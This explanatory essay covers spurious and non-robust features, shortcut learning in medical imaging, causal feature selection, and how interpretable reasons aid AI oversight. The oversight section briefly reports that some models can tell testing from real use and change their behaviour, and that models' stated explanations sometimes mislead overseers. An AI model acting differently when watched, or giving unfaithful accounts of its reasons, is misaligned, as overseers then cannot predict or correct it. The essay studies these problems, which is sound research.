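Non-robust features can cause errors even when nobody has altered the image and conditions have not changed. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and robust networks on 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. With one common network design, both networks were right on 66.1% of the photographs, only the ordinary one on 10.0%, only the robust one on 4.3%, and neither on 19.6%. Across the three designs in the main comparison, only the robust network was right on about 4–5% of photographs, and only the ordinary one on about 8–12%. So non-robust features seem to help more often than they hurt on such photographs, but the harm is not negligible.

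Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail to test whether it caused the errors. The ordinary network then correctly classified 31.8% of the photographs that only the robust network had got right before. But a stronger filter cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that it alone had originally got right.

The harmful detail apparently causes mistakes only in combination with the rest of the image it came from. When Zhang and colleagues transferred it to photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network repeated the original mistake in only 0.17% of cases. Trimming 2% from the edges moved 738 of 2,140 photographs out of the group that only the robust network classified correctly, but it moved 873 others in. Deleting those photographs from a test set would therefore not remove the problem.

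The filter result needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues had selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so any change to its answers could only raise its score on them. Two ordinary networks would also disagree about some photographs. The 31.8% that recovered amounts to about 680 photographs, or 1.4% of the collection. That is a better estimate than the full 4.3% for errors that can be traced to fine detail using the filter.

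### Shortcuts that anyone can see

A feature is spurious if its link to the answer holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere. Many spurious features are easy for people to recognize. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognize cows on grass but not on a beach, and a network that detected grazing sheep on an empty green hillside. The paper calls a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere.

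Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network on images of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout well, but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify by location, although shape or the number of white pixels would also have fit the training data. People can easily recognize all three features, and nothing in the data indicated which one the designers intended.

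The same thing happens with text. The language model BERT did better than chance on a collection of written arguments partly by picking up on the word "not". Its performance dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues.

Visible and invisible shortcuts can occur together in medical imaging. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from an Indiana network. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

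Much of the network's AUC of 0.931 on the combined set came from detecting which hospital each patient had been in. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861 on the combined set.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Hiding the tokens would have left other clues, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect these clues are subtle differences, invisible to people, in how the hospitals take, process and compress images.

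They then varied how useful the shortcut was by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospital systems. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital system varied from group to group.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
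| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on images from the hospital systems it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The gap between the training systems and Indiana is clearer, and it nearly disappeared when the two training systems had equal rates of pneumonia.

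A strict rule would exclude the metal token, because no doctor thinks it bears on pneumonia. Other shortcuts are harder to exclude. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A doctor might well agree that such a patient is more likely to have pneumonia, but the link depends on how the hospital uses its scanners.

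A feature can also be stable without being useful. Zech and colleagues warn that a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, might learn to detect the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat it. Chest tubes are visible and relevant, and they may accompany the condition in every hospital. But a model that relied on them would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Written records contain shortcuts as well. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) found that a hospital model appeared to succeed because different measurements were missing for patients with and without an injury. The model had learned how staff measured the two groups rather than who was at risk.

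### Do known causes travel better?

One possible remedy is to allow only features that experts believe to be causes. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to judge which features were causes. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking counted as causes, and high blood pressure counted as an effect. Obesity was only arguably a cause, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. They trained models on some populations and tested them on others, such as people of a different race in the diabetes task.

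In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features were at least as accurate as models restricted to causes, within the margin of error, on both the original populations and new ones. Restricting models to causes also did not make them more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less on new populations when models used all the features. Models restricted to causes had a smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone. In the five tasks whose features included clear effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy on new populations.

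To check whether their own sorting of features explained the result, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Some subsets did better than the full set only in a task about whether students would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer. Training methods designed to find stable causes did no better than ordinary training on the broader set of possible causes.

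In the study's data, the features people regard as causes did not keep working better than the rest when conditions changed, contrary to the assumption behind the generalization argument. The data consist largely of familiar facts such as age and education, so the study does not compare recognizable features with unfamiliar ones.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that many features Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between populations. In predicting income, one of the three tasks they examined, these included place of birth and race. Many features classed as non-causal were stable. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the classification was wrong or that unmeasured factors distorted the relationships. This defends the theory that causal relationships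 stay stable, but it weakens the practical case for a reason constraint, because experts who had consulted the research still could not pick out the stable features.

Machlanski and colleagues also used a simple simulation to show when true causes do win. The outcome is

*y* = *a**x* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise

where *x* is a cause, **r** is a set of non-causal features, and *s* controls how they relate to the outcome. In training, *s* = 1. When *s* was still 1 in testing, a model with all the features did better. When *s* was −1, so that the non-causal relationship had reversed, a model with only *x* did better.

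To find the tipping point from the formula, suppose that *x* and **r** are independent and average zero, that training data are plentiful, that the noise has variance 1, and that **b** · **r** has variance *V*. The average squared error is then 1 + (1 − *s*)²*V* for the model with all the features and 1 + *s*²*V* for the model with only the cause. The model with all the features is better whenever *s* is above one half, so in this example the non-causal features can lose almost half their strength and still reduce the error. If their relationship reverses completely (*s* = −1), the error is 1 + 4*V* with them and 1 + *V* without them, so keeping them adds 3*V* to the error.

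Changes that large do occur. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) predicted the activity of genes after experimenters had intervened on other genes. When they had intervened on a gene that correlated strongly with the target gene but did not affect it, a model restricted to stable relationships made less severe errors than one that pooled the data. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) showed that in tests where a spurious relationship reverses, high accuracy on familiar data is no longer a strong sign of high accuracy on new data. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data is therefore risky if a reversal is likely.

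In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why models restricted to stable features often lose to ordinary ones on realistic tests. The available data usually do not show which features are stable, and the stable ones may predict poorly. For example, in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering*, three features that mattered in both of two patient groups explained only 52% of the variation in length of hospital stay in one group and 21% in the other. A model with all the features explained 76% in the first group.

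A few labelled cases from the new setting can help users choose which patterns to keep. Kostin and colleagues consider a skin cancer model applied to a population with different skin tones. Its users know that one symptom will look different there, but not whether another will. They can keep only the causes of the disease, which is safe, or also keep the second symptom, which may be more accurate. For linear models with enough data from the old setting, choosing the best of *M* such options takes roughly log(*M*)/Δ labelled local cases, where Δ is the gap in error between the best option and its nearest rival. Large shifts tend to widen this gap, so fewer cases are needed. When the gap is too small to detect, choosing the wrong option adds little error.

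### Attack and ordinary change

Non-robust features fail under deliberate attack by definition. The ordinary medical networks misclassified almost every attacked image, while the robust ones classified 57–74% correctly. This is a strong reason to exclude non-robust features where strangers can tamper with the inputs, even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate in everyday use. The argument is weaker for a laboratory that feeds images directly from its own scanner to the model.

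Adversarial training protects a model only against the small changes it trains the model to handle. Someone could still place a metal token on an X-ray and fool a model that had learned to rely on tokens, even though everyone can see the token.

When conditions change in ordinary ways, whether people can recognize a feature is a weak guide to whether it will keep working. Its source matters more. A pattern that comes from the tumour should survive a change of scanner if the new scanner can still record it, but a pattern that comes from the old scanner should not. Recognition helps when it lets people work out the source, as when a radiologist sees a metal token and knows that a technician put it there. When people don't recognize a pattern, someone has to find its source by experiment.

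## How can a discovery be told from an artefact?

A pattern that predicts the right answer can come from the thing under study, or it can be an artefact, produced by the way the data were gathered or processed. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argued that the dispute over non-robust features had neglected the possibility that some of them may be artefacts. Critics had treated these features as accumulated noise, and defenders as real structure in the data. Buckner was thinking mainly of processing inside the network, but scanners and hospital routines create artefacts too.

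### What each source permits

The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes because the train is moving relative to the listener, not because the driver has changed the note. Anyone who knows this can use the effect, as weather forecasters do when they measure how fast a storm is approaching.

The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is a similar case. A Fourier series rebuilds a signal by adding smooth waves together. If the signal jumps from −1 to +1, the sum of the waves overshoots to about 1.18 before settling down. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal at that point. It could therefore help someone time heartbeats but badly mislead someone setting a pacemaker's voltage.

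Researchers should discard noise, which they can usually detect by testing on data held back from training. They can use an artefact as long as the process that creates it stays the same, but only a real property supports claims about the subject. A model that relies on either an artefact or a real property can score well on tests while the equipment stays the same.

Buckner connects this problem to an older one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped human senses to pick out features worth tracking. That is some reason to favour recognizable features, but Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon the everyday sense of similarity when other features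 worked better. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. These contrasts may explain why a bird's mating display works.

### Race in medical images

The best-studied dispute of this kind concerns X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They trained each network on one of three large collections of chest X-rays from different American hospitals, then tested it on all three. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94–0.99 on the collection used for training and 0.96–0.98 on the others. Radiologists generally believe the task is almost impossible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* supports them, finding that a large chest X-ray model held significantly more demographic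 information than radiologists could detect.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations. In some tests, they checked whether a suspected factor could predict race by itself. In others, they removed or balanced the factor and checked whether a network could still predict race from the image.

| Suspected factor | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
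| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age alone (mammograms gave 0.81) | 0.61 |
| Several together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Disease | Train on data with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |

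In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as accurately from a ninth of the image as from the whole, so the signal was not confined to one place. They also predicted race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks were not relying on proxies for race or on local imaging practices.

Their tests don't fully support that conclusion. A hospital record may list only heart failure, while the X-ray shows how enlarged the heart is, so a network could learn much more about disease from the image than the diagnoses contain. The fall to 0.75 in the last row of the table is also large enough to make disease hard to dismiss as an explanation, though balancing the diseases probably also left fewer images for training, which could account for part of the fall.

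A network that succeeds at other hospitals may still be relying on an artefact. Its success rules out an artefact peculiar to one hospital, such as a metal token, but hospitals may share habits in how they X-ray different groups of patients. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) review later work by Lotter, who found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, contribute heavily to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients using software that describes in words how two sets of images differ. It attributed race prediction largely to non-biological factors that happen to vary with race. But finding a difference between two sets of images does not prove that a network uses it.

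Heart scans give more direct evidence. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) reports that networks could predict race very accurately from single MRI images, mostly using regions outside the heart. Half the time, heat maps of what influenced the networks centred on areas with image artefacts. The year of the scan also varied with race, so the networks might have detected changes in scanning methods. But average fat distribution and bone density also differ between the groups, so the networks might have detected real differences between patients.

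In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues deliberately varied a confounder. They first trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from one hospital system and tested them on another, where the AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63–0.71 for race. They then assembled training sets of equal size that differed in the balance of men and women within each racial group. When the white and non-white groups each had equal numbers of men and women, the AUC for telling white patients from others was 0.57. As the researchers made more of the white patients men and more of the others women, it rose towards 0.84, about the AUC for predicting sex. Changing the racial mix hardly affected the prediction of sex.

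This shows that a network can appear to recognize race when it is recognizing something else. It does not show that the X-ray networks did so, and Duffy and colleagues decline to extend their result to other kinds of image. Real patient groups also differ in many ways. In their data, a simple model given only the patients' other illnesses separated white from non-white patients with an AUC of 0.62. Some of those differences in illness reflect unequal living conditions and access to care. A network can therefore detect real differences between patients' bodies without detecting a biological essence of race.

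### Present in the model, but is it used?

A network trained to find disease may contain information about race without using it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, separated the two questions. A foundation model is a large network that developers adapt to many tasks. It turns each X-ray into a list of numbers *X*, from which a simple classifier predicts findings such as fluid around the lungs. For a characteristic *a*, such as race, Kim and colleagues calculated the part of *X* that a linear formula could predict from *a*, subtracted it, and trained the classifier again:

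*X̃* = *X* − *X̂*(*a*)

dependence = AUC(*X*) − AUC(*X̃*)

If the predictions relied on that part of *X*, the AUC should fall. Kim and colleagues ran this test with six models, ten findings and 24 characteristics, using 230,697 X-rays from one hospital.

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the model | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
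| Black or White race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to extract from the models but mattered most to their predictions. A pattern that researchers can extract from a model is therefore not necessarily one of the model's reasons.

The subtraction removes only linear traces of race. A small neural network could still predict race from the remaining numbers with an AUC of 0.91. A second method that removes nonlinear traces as well gave the same ranking for the five characteristics tested, with race and sex again near the bottom. The models were still less accurate for some racial groups than for others, by an average of 0.069 in AUC, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow that gap. So unequal error rates do not prove that a model makes much use of race.

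Other researchers change the images. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to detect disease in X-rays, then measured how well race could be predicted from the networks' internal numbers. On images from another hospital, cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, about a quarter of the way to chance (0.5), while the AUC for disease barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything but the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for disease to 0.696. On images from the training hospital, cropping made no real difference to either.

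In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, slanted, shrank and warped the training X-rays. Networks trained on the distorted images were worse at identifying race, and the difference in error rates among racial groups fell by 5.45%. Such distortion is useful for discouraging a shortcut, but it does little to identify the source of the signal, because warping disturbs anatomy as well as traces of the equipment.

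A stricter test would change a patient's race in the image and nothing else. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, try to approximate this with an image generator. Let *A* be the recorded race, *Z* everything else about the image, and *ŷ* the model's prediction. The model passes if

E[*ŷ* | do(*A* = *a*), *Z* = *z*] = E[*ŷ* | do(*A* = *a*′), *Z* = *z*]

where "do" means setting race to a chosen value instead of observing it. On artificial data, the test caught 96.1% of biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones. Everything depends on the generator separating race from the rest of the image. If a hospital X-rayed Black and White patients with different machines, the generator might learn to change the marks of the machine and call the result a change of race. Ma and colleagues say that how models predict demographic groups remains unclear.

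The race signal is clearly not noise. The evidence suggests that it is a mixture of artefacts, disease and average bodily differences, but nobody has established the proportions. A hospital could defend using a model that contains this signal if tests showed that the model's diagnoses did not depend on the signal, but the hospital could not treat the signal as a discovery about race.

### Chess ideas and Go blunders

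Games offer a firmer check, because the rules determine whether a program wins, and so whether a pattern helps it win. To choose a chess move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers some to others. In the study in which four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues recorded the program's internal numbers along preferred and rejected continuations. They then looked for candidate concepts in the form of directions, which are weighted combinations of those numbers, that were consistently higher along the preferred continuations. They favoured combinations that used few numbers.

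Researchers looking for new chess concepts in AlphaZero filtered the candidates in two ways. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that showed it strongly. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. To check that the concept was new, they compared patterns from AlphaZero's own games with patterns from top human games, and kept it if AlphaZero's patterns explained it better than the human ones did.

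The first filter is weak evidence by itself, because an earlier version of a program is closely related to the later one, as were the models that passed on a preference for owls through number lists. The test with grandmasters was a much more independent check. They solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied the continuations AlphaZero had chosen, and then solved new puzzles. No comparison group practised on other puzzles, so some of their improvement may have come from getting used to unusual positions. It is also hard to know whether the players learned the program's concept or a human idea that leads to similar moves.

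A strong program's wins do not show that every pattern it relies on is sound. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues reported training an attacker against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker did not play Go well in the ordinary sense, but it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering it into serious blunders. Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

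Later researchers tried training on constructed positions that exposed the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. KataGo's patterns had survived millions of games against itself, but those games had rarely tested it in the positions where it failed. A concept taken from such a program deserves trust in the kinds of position where it has been tested.

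### Testing an unfamiliar pattern

An obvious test is whether independently built models find the same pattern. Buckner compares this to triangulation in sociology, where researchers put the same question to people by several imperfect methods and trust an answer on which the methods agree. Suppose a real property would show up in each of five networks with probability 0.9, and a quirk of network design with probability 0.3. If the networks are independent, finding the pattern in all five multiplies the odds in favour of a real property by

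(0.9 / 0.3)⁵ = 243

If the pattern is instead an artefact in images that all five networks trained on, each might also find it with probability 0.9. The factor is then 1, and the networks' agreement doesn't help tell a discovery from an artefact. The Go programs show the danger, since several had learned the same mistake. The networks therefore also need to be trained on independent data.

Testing a pattern on data from a new source helps for the same reason. The pneumonia network that recognized hospitals became less accurate on data from Indiana. The race signal persisted in data from other hospitals, which rules out artefacts confined to one hospital but not those that many hospitals share. A new source is therefore most useful when it differs in the feature suspected of producing the pattern. If portable scanners are the suspected cause, a second hospital that uses them in the same way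 adds little.

Changing either the subject or the equipment, while leaving the other alone, can separate the remaining possibilities. A listener on the train hears no drop in pitch, although the horn is the same. In medicine, researchers could image the same patients on two machines, or different patients on one machine with the same settings. A pattern that changes with the machine is an artefact, while one that stays with the patient across machines is probably a property of the patient. Changing only the training data, as Duffy and colleagues did, shows what a network can use. Altering a finished image shows what the network does use, but may remove several things at once.

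Teaching people the pattern, as researchers did with the ophthalmologists, can make it recognizable without showing where it came from. Radiologists could learn to spot a hospital's metal token, but the token would still be an artefact. If teaching fails, the pattern may still be real, just as the extra colours birds see are real even though people can't see them.

Researchers may need a separate theory of the patterns inside networks. Early image generators left a faint checkerboard grain in their pictures. Engineers traced it to the size of the steps in which the network enlarged an image, and could then predict and remove it. Buckner wants similar explanations for non-robust features, beginning with a catalogue of their kinds and the network designs that produce each. Without this catalogue, researchers who try to triangulate do not know which aspects of a network to vary.

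### Will capable systems converge on human concepts?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if capable systems ended up with the same concepts as people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that they largely will, a claim called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about them that matters at a distance comes down to a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. In mathematical terms, if *X* is a system in full detail and *Y* is something far away from it, there should be a short summary *f*(*X*) for which

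I(*X*; *Y* | *f*(*X*)) ≈ 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another. The equation means that once you know the summary, the remaining detail gives you almost no further information about distant things. Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems have such summaries, that human concepts correspond to them, and that a wide variety of minds will learn them.

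There may be good ways to summarize the world that people have not found. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts different outcomes for different kinds of concept. A better system may have no better way to identify dogs and chairs than by the features people use, since people drew those categories. In physics and mathematics, people keep replacing their own concepts with more useful ones, so a system that surpassed them would probably do the same. Concepts made for a particular purpose, such as a pawn in chess, arise only when someone has that purpose, and a system with new tasks would invent new concepts. AlphaZero's chess ideas fit this last prediction.

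The essay also says that limited computing power could favour familiar concepts. Quantum mechanics is more accurate than classical mechanics, but using it to calculate where a cannonball will land wastes computation, so a system with limited computing power would have reason to keep the simpler idea. This reason weakens as computing power grows, and some advanced concepts make problems easier to solve.

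In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow more capable, their internal descriptions of the world become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. To measure this, they gave images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then checked whether both models represented the same other items as most similar to each one. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall came from measurement noise or real differences between the models.

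In 2025 Jha and colleagues tested a stronger version on text. They learned to translate one model's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent passages) into another's without any examples of the same passage embedded by both. This would be impossible if the two models arranged meanings in unrelated ways. But both models had learned from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts, so their agreement may come from the writing rather than from the world it describes.

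Networks of several designs also detect the same patterns in photographs, even though people can't see them. If models keep converging, unfamiliar patterns could become easier to confirm, because many models would share them, without becoming any easier for people to recognize.

### Features with the wrong names

Language models offer a way to look at concepts directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to split a model's internal numbers *x* into a long list of features *f*, most of them zero at any moment, and then to rebuild *x* from the list. The version developed by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, minimizes

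‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt version and *λ* sets how strongly the training discourages active features. Another language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". People can check the label by turning the feature up or down and watching how the model's writing changes.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, using more than 30,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Some features matched their labels. One responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers increased its activation, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

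Other features did not match their labels. A feature in a later layer, also labelled as coffee, responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about a funeral using "casket" instead. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to the exposure of a photograph, and one labelled "Morocco" responded to other words containing "mor". Ronge and colleagues could find no meaningful interpretation for many other features.

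The mislabelled features are less alien than they first seem. Anyone can recognize the letters "coff" once someone points them out, so that feature was simple but wrongly labelled. The features with no apparent meaning are better candidates for alien concepts, but Ronge and colleagues chose examples by hand and did not estimate how common such features are. Seeing no meaning in a few passages is also weak evidence that none exists.

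The autoencoder could have produced some of these features itself. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting numbers. In one large case, two autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. The other 70% could still be real, since each autoencoder may have found a different subset of the model's concepts, but a feature that appears in only one run has failed the simplest test of being independent of the autoencoder. Nobody can say whether such a feature is a concept the model uses or a by-product of the autoencoder until it appears in other runs and changing it alters the model's output as expected.

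## What do recognizable reasons let an overseer do?

Finding out what drives a model takes a lot of work, and the result is most useful to overseers, who decide whether a system may go into use, monitor it, and can correct or stop it. The argument for giving them recognizable reasons is that they cannot test a system in every situation it will meet. If they know why it acts, the argument goes, they can predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested, find right answers that it reached for wrong reasons, and spot a bad intention before it leads to harm.

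### What testing misses

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defends the first premise by arguing that nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail at a complex task. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, because engineers can calculate how imprecise their estimate of a missile's position is, but they cannot calculate anything about a scenario missing from their list. The paper also accepts that people don't need explanations when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when long study and real use have given them grounds to trust a system.

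Even failures of a known kind are hard to find if they are rare. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and testers run it *n* times. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. A system that passes 10,000 tests could therefore still plausibly fail 3 times in 10,000, or 300 times a day in a service that handles a million requests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) names rare risks, unfamiliar inputs and answers that a model gives for an unexpected reason as weak points of learning about a model from examples. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

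*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which concerns research into the calculations inside networks, goes further and overstates the case. It calls predicting a model's behaviour in new conditions "arguably impossible" without understanding those calculations, but Zech and colleagues ran their pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana and found that it did worse there, without examining its calculations. They first had to suspect that a change of hospital might matter, though, and knowing a model's reasons can suggest which tests to run.

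### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk came from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project's researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. On another set they led by about 0.02.

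A less accurate model produced its findings as written rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors. Besides the aggressive treatment that lowered these patients' death rate, the doctors pointed out that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and reach hospital sooner. The model had estimated

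P(death | asthma, usual care)

but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs

P(death | asthma, sent home)

Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want the first number, so the same rule would be right for the insurer but dangerous for the hospital.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive extra care and so look safer than they were. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

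Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. Their new model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *p* is the probability of death and *β*₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, changes the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of facts. Doctors can look at every curve and redraw any that they distrust. The researchers also built a model of this kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

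| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a sequence of small models) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s rules had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, were at lower risk because they received earlier and more intensive care. The heart-rate curve revealed that the records contained no heart rate between 40 and 120, because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

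The case supports the claim that readable reasons help people find right answers reached for wrong reasons, but only indirectly, because nobody read the neural networks. A cruder model trained on the same data had learned the asthma pattern, and the researchers inferred that the networks had too. This is plausible, but the networks had probably also learned a pattern about chest pain that was not in the cruder model. A readable stand-in may therefore show only part of what another model has learned from the same data. The asthma rule also looked absurd to anyone who read it, and a wrong rule that sounded sensible might have gone unnoticed.

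Size also limits oversight. The model for return visits had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing doctors the terms that matter most for a particular patient, but this explains one prediction at a time and leaves most of the model unchecked.

### Predicting the next answer

Language models can state their reasons in words, which allows a direct test of whether reasons help with prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient with chest pain or an employee who might resign, and asked each for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Another model then predicted how the first would answer a similar case that differed in at most two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from *A*₀ to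 *A*₁, it scores

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

which is the share of possible improvement that it delivers. A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, scores one third. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some access to their own workings.

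Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An overseer would easily have recognized the stated principle but predicted the wrong choice from it.

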